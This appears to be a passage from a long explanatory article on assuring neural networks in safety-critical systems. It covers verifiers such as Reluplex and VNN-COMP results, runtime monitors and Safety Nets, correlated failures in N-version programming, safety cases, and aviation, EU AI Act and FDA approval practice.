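Two units give four cases, and each further unit can double the number, so a 300-unit network could have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases. Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Verifiers succeed in practice because they can usually rule out most cases without examining each one.

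One way to do this is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. When a sum *z* is between −2 and 2, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 2)/2. Using this line for both units gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The two *x*<sub>2</sub> terms cancel, so the bound falls from 4 to 3 without any splitting. Modern verifiers calculate such bounds through the whole network. If the bound does not meet the limit, they split one unit into its on and off cases and calculate a bound for each. They drop any case whose bound meets the limit and split the rest further. Each split also narrows the possible ranges of other units, which often shows that a unit is always on or always off and needs no split. This method is called branch and bound.

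Verifiers can also split the input ranges. If an engineer cuts the range of *x*<sub>2</sub> into four pieces of width 0.5, the simple interval method gives a bound of 2.5 for each piece, which proves the limit. Splitting works well for networks with five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, but less well for image networks, which have thousands.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. In a trial with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple problems, while four general-purpose logic solvers and a commercial optimiser solved at most three each.

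The researchers then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks:

| Property | Proved | Violated | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (a low score is good) | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two properties, 42 networks each) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
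| Six properties that each concern a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Reluplex proved 130 of these 171 combinations of property and network. Proofs of the distant-intruder property averaged about 2.7 hours per network. The splitting stayed manageable because, once Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often settled all the others.

People had to judge whether the violations mattered. The researchers decided that the 35 networks that broke the second property were behaving acceptably, because these networks tend to repeat the previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The property was therefore a poor requirement. The violation in the single-network group was a real disagreement with the lookup table, which simulations had also revealed. The developers planned to fix it by retraining the network, after which they would have to repeat every proof for it.

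The ten properties also don't establish that the networks always agree with the table, or that an aircraft following the advice will avoid the intruder. Two of the Reluplex researchers, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, later proved properties of the second kind for simplified versions of the system. Reluplex's own results are slightly uncertain because it used rounded arithmetic for speed and could not guarantee that rounding never affected an answer.

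### Verifiers in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition in which researchers compare their verifiers. The competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems, which used the same ten properties but now applied the first four to all 45 networks. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three of the thirteen tools solved all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed less than three seconds. Graphics processors account for some of the speed-up since 2017, and better bounds account for much of the rest.

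In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built that verifier in two months with an AI coding agent.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, and the winner proved all 18 properties set for it. A network's size alone is therefore no longer the obstacle, although Levy and Perl argue that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The size of the input region matters at least as much. For one ACAS Xu situation, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same if each input changed by up to 0.01, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. The proofs about the largest network also cover only small changes to particular photographs.

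Some smaller networks did much worse. Forty-five problems covered three traffic-sign recognisers with 0.9 to 1.8 million weights. For 36 of them, the winning tool found a slightly altered sign that the network misread, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

Verifiers are programs too, so they have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. Some of these were invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time but do not hide a danger. A false proof is worse and harder to notice. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers (a newer type of image network), while the winner reported 123. ACT may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof on these because the problem setters had already removed most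 of the images for which they could find a counterexample.

A company that used such a verifier in place of tests would have to qualify it. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. An assessor would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

The competition's new specification format can also express properties involving more than one network. This could help with retraining, because developers could ask whether the new version's output ever differs from the old one's by more than a set amount within a given region.

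### Small pixel changes as a substitute

The ACAS Xu properties can be written as formulas because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write "the image contains a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels, so a verifier has no formal property to prove. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that many of the properties developers want from a learned component have no formal specification.

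Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove local robustness.

Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks that one of the organisers trained to be robust, using recent methods. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

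| Images | Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of 8 levels out of 255 is about 3% of the range. Making the CIFAR-10 network resist changes of that size greatly reduced its ordinary accuracy, and proofs still covered only about a third of the images. A wider network designed to resist changes of 2 levels was slightly more accurate (85.4%), but its certified accuracy fell to 60.3%, partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images. These results are far from what a braking system would need, and robustness may not be the right property to prove.

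Robustness only means that the answer does not change, so a detector that reported "no pedestrian" for every image would be perfectly robust. The proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods of images already collected and labelled, and a person who turns sideways changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels.

Some of the competition's problems come closer to real conditions. One set covers camera movements, and verifiers settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another set uses a simplified version of YOLO, the family of detectors in the SMIRK emergency brake. The winner proved for 66 of 72 images that at least one box would still identify the object after any small change to the pixels. Those images have 2,704 pixels, while SMIRK's have more than 130 times as many.

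A different approach is to train a second network to draw the images. In one set of problems, this generator draws a scene from the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the network being checked estimates the distance from the picture. Because there are only five inputs, the verifier can check a whole range of scenes at once. The winning verifier proved that the estimate stayed close to the true distance in 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. However, such a proof covers only scenes the generator can draw, so developers would still need to show that its pictures resemble real camera images.

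### Overriding the network with ordinary code

Engineers can sometimes enforce a limit instead of proving that a network stays within it. The two-unit network's command stays at or below 2.5 if the program sends `min(y, 2.5)` to the steering. A reviewer can check this line in seconds, and it works for a network of any size, even after a bad retraining.

A runtime monitor applies the same idea to more complicated rules and switches to a simple fallback when the network's proposed action breaks one. Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. A monitor could use satellite positioning to measure the aircraft's distance from the centre line and stop it if it strays more than two metres. Developers can build the monitor and the brakes to a high assurance level by conventional methods, so they need less evidence about the network.

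They still need some. If the network let the aircraft drift off the line every few minutes, the aircraft would keep stopping on taxiways, which is a hazard in itself. The rule also has to leave room for the fallback to work, so the two metres must include the distance the aircraft covers before it stops.

### A stored list of the network's mistakes

For collision avoidance, the original table allows a more complete guard. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, describes a system that combines networks with a much smaller table of their mistakes. The developers train the networks, run them on every point of the grid, and store the correct advice for each point where the networks are wrong. In flight, the program uses the stored advice if the situation is in the smaller table, and the networks' advice otherwise. The combined system therefore gives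 the correct advice at every grid point, however poor the networks are, though better networks need a smaller table of mistakes.

The researchers built two of these "Safety Nets" for simplified, open-source relatives of the real systems: HCAS, which advises horizontal turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
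| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The percentages work out to about 7,500 stored mistakes for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. Both systems produced an answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer, and ACAS X needs one answer a second.

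The developers trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally invalidate the test. It is legitimate here because the grid contains every case the guarantee covers, so the networks need to memorise the grid and do not have to generalise to unseen points.

But the guarantee applies only at the grid points. The program rounds each real situation to the nearest point, and with 41 values for a full circle of bearings, neighbouring points are about 9 degrees apart. The original tables blend the advice of neighbouring points instead of rounding. An earlier Safety Net from another team avoided this gap. It divided a restricted version of ACAS Xu into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers (including Reluplex) to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and stored the table's advice for every box that the verifiers could not confirm.

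The researchers have demonstrated the guarantee but have not yet shown that the method saves memory at full scale. They compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that table is for a much more detailed system than HCAS or VCAS. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets themselves. The researchers estimate that more efficient storage would shrink the VCAS version to about 20 MiB, and they warn that a full-scale system would be considerably larger than their prototypes.

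The method also requires a complete table of correct answers. Applying it to a pedestrian detector would require a list of every image the detector gets wrong, which nobody could compile.

### One in 10 million, if the failures are independent

When no such table exists, a monitor will sometimes miss a mistake. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 demands and its monitor misses a danger once in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one undetected failure in 10 million, but that is correct only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. In general,

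$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{network fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses, given that the network fails})$$

In the worst case, the monitor's misses all fall on demands where the network also fails. The monitor then misses one in ten of the network's failures, and the combined failure rate is one in 10,000, a thousand times higher than the product of the two rates.

The network and the monitor can fail together even without sharing a fault. Suppose that 1% of demands occur in fog, and that both fail only in fog. To have overall failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the network must fail on 10% of foggy demands and the monitor on 1%. Even if they fail independently within the fog, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 of all demands, or one in 100,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in 10 million expected if their failures were independent across all demands.

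Testing the two parts separately cannot reveal this. Directly showing a combined failure rate of one in 10 million requires 30 million demands without a joint failure under the zero-failure rule, the same number as for a single component. Using a monitor to reduce testing therefore depends on an argument for why the two parts would fail on different occasions.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

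In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed that separate teams each write a version of the same program, and that a computer run all the versions and take a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the vote is far more reliable than any one of them. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities, without communicating with each other, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million random inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent programs would.

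Avižienis and other supporters of the method objected that the students had not followed the disciplined process it requires. Knight and Leveson replied that they had claimed only that nobody should assume independence when calculating reliability, not that the method was useless. Their claim has held up well. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures to ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning, which a stricter process would not necessarily remove.

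In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

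Many of the faulty versions shared one geometrical mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. These versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Changing the programming language or the company behind the model did not prevent the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

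Voting still reduced the average number of failures in the million tests, from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. This supports Les Hatton's argument that several versions can be worthwhile even if their failures are related. But if three versions had failed independently at the average rate, their vote would have been wrong less than once in the million tests. Voting removed mistakes that were rare among the versions, including those of one version that failed more than 10,000 times, but it did not remove the common mistake. The experiment used only one specification, so the size of the benefit may differ for other programs.

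A monitor has a better chance than a second version because it does a different, simpler job. The taxiing monitor does not look for the centre line in an image, so it cannot misread the image as the network might. Developers can strengthen the argument by giving the monitor its own sensor, specification and team. They still have to look for causes that would affect both parts, such as an error in the airport map if they used it to label the network's training images and the monitor also relies on it.

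Because the monitor is simple, an assessor can use a different calculation, based on the "probability of perfection" that Littlewood and Strigini discuss for whole programs. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the monitor contains no fault that could make it miss a danger. A perfect monitor keeps the system safe whatever the network does, and at worst a faulty one misses every network failure. The chance of an undetected failure is then at most 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. The monitor and network don't have to fail independently, because the calculation already assumes that their failures overlap completely. To reach one in 10 million, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure that the monitor is perfect.

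Such confidence may be reasonable for a few dozen lines of code with a proof. Bensalem and colleagues consider it implausible for a machine-learning model in a real application, because its failures are too easy to find. The assessor must also be sure that the monitor's rule is right, because a monitor that correctly implements the wrong rule is as faulty, for this purpose, as one with a programming error.

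### When the monitor also has to see

Ordinary sensors can check some of the conditions in an operational design domain. A clock and a light sensor can detect dusk, satellite positioning can identify the road, and the speedometer can show whether the car is within its speed limit. But SMIRK's domain also requires clear weather, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. To check for a second pedestrian, the monitor must detect pedestrians, which is the task that needed a neural network.

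This is why part of SMIRK's monitor is itself a trained network. That network can catch some kinds of distribution shift by measuring whether an image is unfamiliar, but the detector can also be wrong about familiar images. Both networks also use the same camera image, so mist on the lens could affect both. The developers can therefore no longer argue that the monitor is perfect, and must again estimate how often two related networks fail together.

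A separate sensor such as radar can help, but a radar monitor that stopped the car for every obstacle would bring back the unnecessary braking that SMIRK's camera is meant to prevent. The monitor would have to identify objects to ignore the harmless ones.

### When there is no safe fallback

Even a perfect monitor is useful only if the system can do something safe when the monitor raises an alarm. A radiotherapy machine can switch off its beam, and a car on an empty road can stop. But a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

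Designers have sometimes chosen a fallback that is safe for one component but dangerous for the whole vehicle, such as the shutdown of the Ariane 5 inertial units on an error and the failsafe mode of the Boeing 787's generator controllers.

The right fallback can also depend on the situation. Keeping an airliner's spoilers shut is safe in the air but dangerous on a short, wet runway, so a monitor has to detect whether the aircraft is in the air or on the ground. In collision avoidance, giving no advice when an intruder is close can be fatal, and so can advising a turn in the wrong direction. A Safety Net can override the network in this case only because it stores a table of correct advice. Without that table, a monitor might detect that the network's advice was wrong but be unable to determine the correct turn.

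## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Developers usually submit a mixture of review records, test results, proofs about limited regions and a description of the monitor. The evidence rarely includes a complete proof, and the monitor can rarely handle every failure, so the assessor has to decide whether all of this justifies putting the system into service. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision so that other people can challenge it.

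### A safety case for automatic braking

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes hard for no reason less than once in a million kilometres". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a driving log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it would have to explain why the roads in the log resemble the roads customers will use. A good case also lists known doubts that remain unresolved.

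Suppose a carmaker wants to add automatic braking for pedestrians to a car whose driver stays in charge. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera image, radar confirms that something is there, and ordinary software applies the brakes. If the network misses a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than in a car without the system, provided they are still watching the road. Needless braking is a new danger, mainly to the car behind. The top claim might therefore be that, in daylight and at up to 60 km/h, the system prevents more serious injuries than it causes. The maker could support it with these claims:

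| Claim | Rests mainly on | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements deal with missed pedestrians, needless braking and inattentive drivers | Process | Hazard analysis, independent review | Drivers may rely on the system more than expected |
| The data cover the stated conditions | Process | Data requirements, tagged images | Some conditions may have occurred to nobody |
| The car brakes in at least 90% of encounters with a pedestrian in its path | Tests | Encounters the developers had not seen | Staged encounters may differ from real ones |
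| The car brakes hard for no reason less than once in a million kilometres | Tests | Road driving with the radar check active | One object may fool both camera and radar |
| Needless braking never removes more than 25 km/h | Monitor | Review and proof of a short program | The brakes may respond late |
| The maker will notice if performance gets worse | Monitoring in use | Reports of hard braking from customers' cars | A missed pedestrian produces no braking to report |

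Under the zero-failure rule, the claim about needless braking requires 3 million kilometres of driving without any needless braking. Fifty test cars, each covering 400 km a day, would take 150 days to drive that far. After retraining the network, the maker would have to repeat the drive or justify reusing the old evidence.

The monitor limits the harm by ending automatic braking after one second. At 7 m/s², that slows the car by 7 m/s, or about 25 km/h, however often the network is wrong. But the limit also weakens the protection, because a car that was doing 50 km/h is still doing about 25 km/h when the automatic braking ends, unless the driver has taken over. An assessor should check that the maker measured the system's benefit with this limit in place.

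### The weakest link

The claim that the data cover the stated conditions is the weakest, because several other claims depend on it. If nobody thought of people on crutches, they are probably missing from both the training images and the test encounters, and customers' cars will not report failures to detect them.

The assessor can ask which kind of pedestrian the developers discovered most recently, and how. If a new kind turned up in the last week of data collection, there are probably more to find.

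Statistics can put a rough number on this. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of observations}}$$

Suppose engineers record 10,000 encounters on randomly chosen journeys and sort them into kinds, such as a child running out from behind a van. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, about 0.4% of future encounters will be of a kind missing from the data. The network may still handle many of these correctly. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters, so it doesn't solve the problem of measuring completeness, which the MLEAP project also failed to solve. But an assessor can challenge this estimate, and engineers can test it by recording more journeys,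 which is hard to do with a statement that the data are complete.

The driver is another weak point. In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and the Tempe crash showed why. A maker whose case relies on an attentive driver needs evidence of what drivers do after months of using the system, not just a sentence in the owner's manual.

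### Goals instead of prescribed methods

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It lists hazards and common mistakes the case must address, but it lets the developer choose the methods and sets no minimum mileage or accuracy. It is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not directly cover the braking system above.

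A goal-based standard like this suits neural networks because a prescribed method is useful only if it achieves its purpose. A developer required to measure MC/DC on a network can do so and learn almost nothing. If the requirement is instead to show that testing would have exposed unintended behaviour, the developer has to admit that the coverage figure doesn't show this and offer better evidence. Standards can safely prescribe methods once long experience has shown that they work, but the industry doesn't have that experience with networks.

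The disadvantage of a flexible standard is that it relies more on the assessor's judgment. Two assessors may reach opposite verdicts on the same case, and an authority with few machine-learning specialists may accept a weak case. A flexible standard also cannot make up for methods that have not yet been invented.

Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases rely on the product staying the same, while some AI applications depend on a model that another company can update without notice. The carmaker can avoid this by freezing the network's weights. Lee and colleagues also note that many AI safety arguments compare the AI with an existing human or automated system that nobody ever formally certified. "No worse than a human driver" is one such argument, and it can be no stronger than the data on human drivers.

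### The objection from confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, has raised this objection to safety cases. She wants engineers to spend their effort looking for ways a system could be dangerous.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The accident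 shows that a long, official-looking safety case can hide the lack of a real search for hazards. It doesn't show that the format was to blame, because a complacent team could have botched any other kind of safety analysis too.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) respond by making safety cases more rigorous. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. They acknowledge that this can require more evidence.

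The braking case fails this test. All six claims in the table could be true while the system injured more people than it saved, a gap that a looser argument would have hidden. Suppose that without the system, these cars would seriously injure one pedestrian per 100 million kilometres, and that automatic braking would prevent half of these injuries, or one per 200 million kilometres. Over that distance, the fourth claim allows the system to brake needlessly up to 200 times. If more than one of those 200 caused a serious injury, the system would do more harm than good. The maker therefore has to add claims about how many injuries the system prevents and how often needless braking hurts someone, and find evidence for both.

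Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong, and to refute each one or justify accepting the doubt that remains. Evidence for a claim is stronger when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. For example, if a good detector passes a test 95% of the time, a pass is weak evidence that a detector is good when a bad one would pass 60% of the time, but strong evidence when a bad one would pass only 1% of the time. This approach should reduce confirmation bias, especially if someone other than the author looks for the defeaters, but there is little evidence on whether it leads to safer products.

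Small doubts also add up. If the finished braking case relies on ten claims and the assessor is 99% sure of each, the doubt about the top claim could reach 10%. That might be tolerable for a driving aid that can be switched off remotely, but it would be far too much for a flight-control system.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since applied their experience with critical systems to AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, written for a UK AI Safety Institute conference. They worry that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that would justify confidence in how the system will behave. In the braking system, a boundary around the camera and network would leave out the driver and the car behind. Bloomfield and Rushby add that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and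 that everyday methods do not scale up to provide it. Tan summarises their 2025 advice that where engineers can provide only weak assurance for a component, the architecture should compensate, for example with a strongly assured guard.

### What aviation authorities accept

As of December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has final, general rules for approving neural networks on aircraft. Both consider applications case by case.

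EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. This issue adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

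In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two agencies from the viewpoint of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. They report that EASA will at first accept only networks that are below levels A and B and trained offline on labelled examples. A network also doesn't get a lower assurance level merely for being a small part of a larger system.

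The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that could do for neural networks what DO-178C does for written software. Their committee said in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, that it was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. Tan still described the standard as a draft in October 2026. The first version covers only networks whose weights stay fixed in service, and only up to level C, so a developer cannot use it if the hazard analysis leads to level A or B. It also leaves out human factors and information security.

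Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA objects that the draft concentrates more on the development process than on the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the network and show that the deployed system meets them. These are its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. This shifts the emphasis to the finished network, but applicants still face the problem of showing that their data are complete.

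The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps existing aviation requirements where they are adequate and starts with low-risk uses. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It also tells engineers to treat AI as an algorithm and never as a person, because the designer remains responsible for what the AI does. The agency has been slow to turn these principles into general policy. On 28 September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

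The FAA is also funding research on alternatives to DO-178C. One of them, the Overarching Properties, replaces a long list of objectives with three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people need, correctness means that the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS failed on intent, and the 787's counter failed on correctness. Innocuity is especially hard to show for a neural network, because engineers can't point to the parts that its specification doesn't require.

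Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, built an argument of this kind for a network that helps steer an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assumed that the system was level A to make the exercise demanding. The work isn't FAA policy, and because the system is hypothetical, the paper shows how a level A argument might be structured but not that anyone could gather the evidence for it.

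### The EU AI Act, cars, trains and medical devices

The EU AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components of many regulated products. When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

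The duties don't apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains. The EU has to build them into the rules for each sector, which is why EASA is writing its own rules. Medical devices come under both the Act and medical law.

European authorities approve a car's emergency braking by testing the complete car on a track, using a dummy pedestrian in some tests. In the United States, makers certify their own cars against federal standards. Neither process includes a separate approval of the neural network. The maker determines the network's integrity level under ISO 26262 through its hazard analysis, and guidance such as ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. Track tests can show that emergency braking works in a few standard situations, but they involve far too few encounters to measure a low failure rate.

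Railways already use safety cases, which the European standard EN 50129 requires for signalling equipment. Trains depend less on recognising objects than cars do, because signals and track circuits keep trains apart. A railway can therefore use a neural network to spot obstacles and leave keeping trains apart to conventional equipment.

The FDA has gone furthest in authorising neural networks. In April 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and refers patients without a doctor interpreting the image. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The 12.6% miss rate is easier to accept because many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a later test to catch it. The same rate would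 be unacceptable in a flight control system and much less acceptable in a machine that controls a radiation beam.

### Which networks have approval

| System | Task of the network | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | FDA class II (moderate risk) | Authorised in 2018 |
| Collins Aerospace cruise-level function | Suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot | D | FAA has approved a means of compliance |
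| PilotEye | Detects other aircraft in camera images | C (planned) | No public report of approval |

FDA classes are based on the risk of the whole device and aren't equivalent to aviation's software levels.

Collins chose its cruise-level function because a failure would do little harm. A small network replaces a slower calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the project shows that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. The approved document records how such a network could comply with the rules, but the approval does not cover a product for sale. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins said at a 2025 panel that the project was meant to test the certification path.

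PilotEye, from Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne, would be more significant, because a pilot might rely on it to notice an aircraft they had missed. Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* dates the application to December 2021 and gives Level C as the planned level. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the developers expected approval by early 2025. In August 2025, Destinus and Daedalean announced that Destinus would acquire Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned aircraft, according to AOPA, a US pilots' association.

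No neural network is publicly known to have approval at level A or B. According to the FAA's roadmap, developers used machine learning to produce the risk models for ACAS X, the newest collision-avoidance system. In flight, however, ACAS X uses tables of results, and the neural networks that compress such tables are still at the research stage.

### Four positions

EASA's initial policy and the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard both keep networks out of the most critical functions. This fits the evidence, since nobody has shown that a trained network can meet the requirements for level A. But the restriction may also rule out some uses where the alternative is worse. Paul and colleagues mention a backup for when the pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. If nobody can land the aircraft, even a mediocre automatic landing system could save lives. The system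 would have to stay off in every normal flight, though, and the switch that keeps it off would itself need level A assurance.

EASA, SAE and EUROCAE also want to extend process standards to networks, with learning assurance replacing some of code review. A common process gives assessors records they can compare, and it catches mistakes in data and version control. Its supporters cannot yet say how much a well-run process reduces the failure rate. That is also true of DO-178C, but conventional software has decades of good service.

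Others would rely more on results. Waymo uses its crash record to argue that its cars reduce harm. In aviation, Ford wants engineers to verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* similarly opposes stricter safety requirements for machine learning than for conventional systems with the same risk. Setting the same safety target for both is reasonable, but the same evidence may not be enough, because reviewers can't read a network the way they read written code. Service records are also of little use for assessing failures so rare that a fleet would see one in decades.

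Bloomfield and Rushby would minimise trust in neural networks and use simpler, well-assured components as guards to keep them within limits. Some developers already work this way. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby told the 2025 panel that the company's autonomous flight system uses machine learning for only three functions: navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. If a network fails, the surrounding hardware and software should detect the fault, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. This approach is the best option where a simple check and a safe fallback exist. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard often needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, and in those cases they suggest using several different guards and narrower operating conditions.

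These positions overlap, and many people hold more than one. The positions differ mainly on what to do when a network would be useful but no simple component can check it and its failures would be too rare to measure.

### The National Academies' findings and research agenda

The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. These components rely on statistical assumptions that give too little weight to rare events, and they can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The committee also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. It called for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields, along with new standards, regulations and tests. Its study covered physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power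 grids, and described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

The committee wants developers to redesign components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain. It also says that components will never be perfect and that system designers must allow for this. Both aims are sensible, but they compete for money and attention, and the committee doesn't say how far engineers should pursue the first before turning to the second.

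Much of its research agenda concerns data and what networks learn from them. The goals include better tools to specify and collect data, shared test sets for safety-critical tasks, and practical ways to detect when a network has learned an irrelevant pattern, like the snow behind the bears. Other goals are explanation and verification methods that work on larger networks, and measures of safety for particular tasks and scenarios instead of general accuracy scores.

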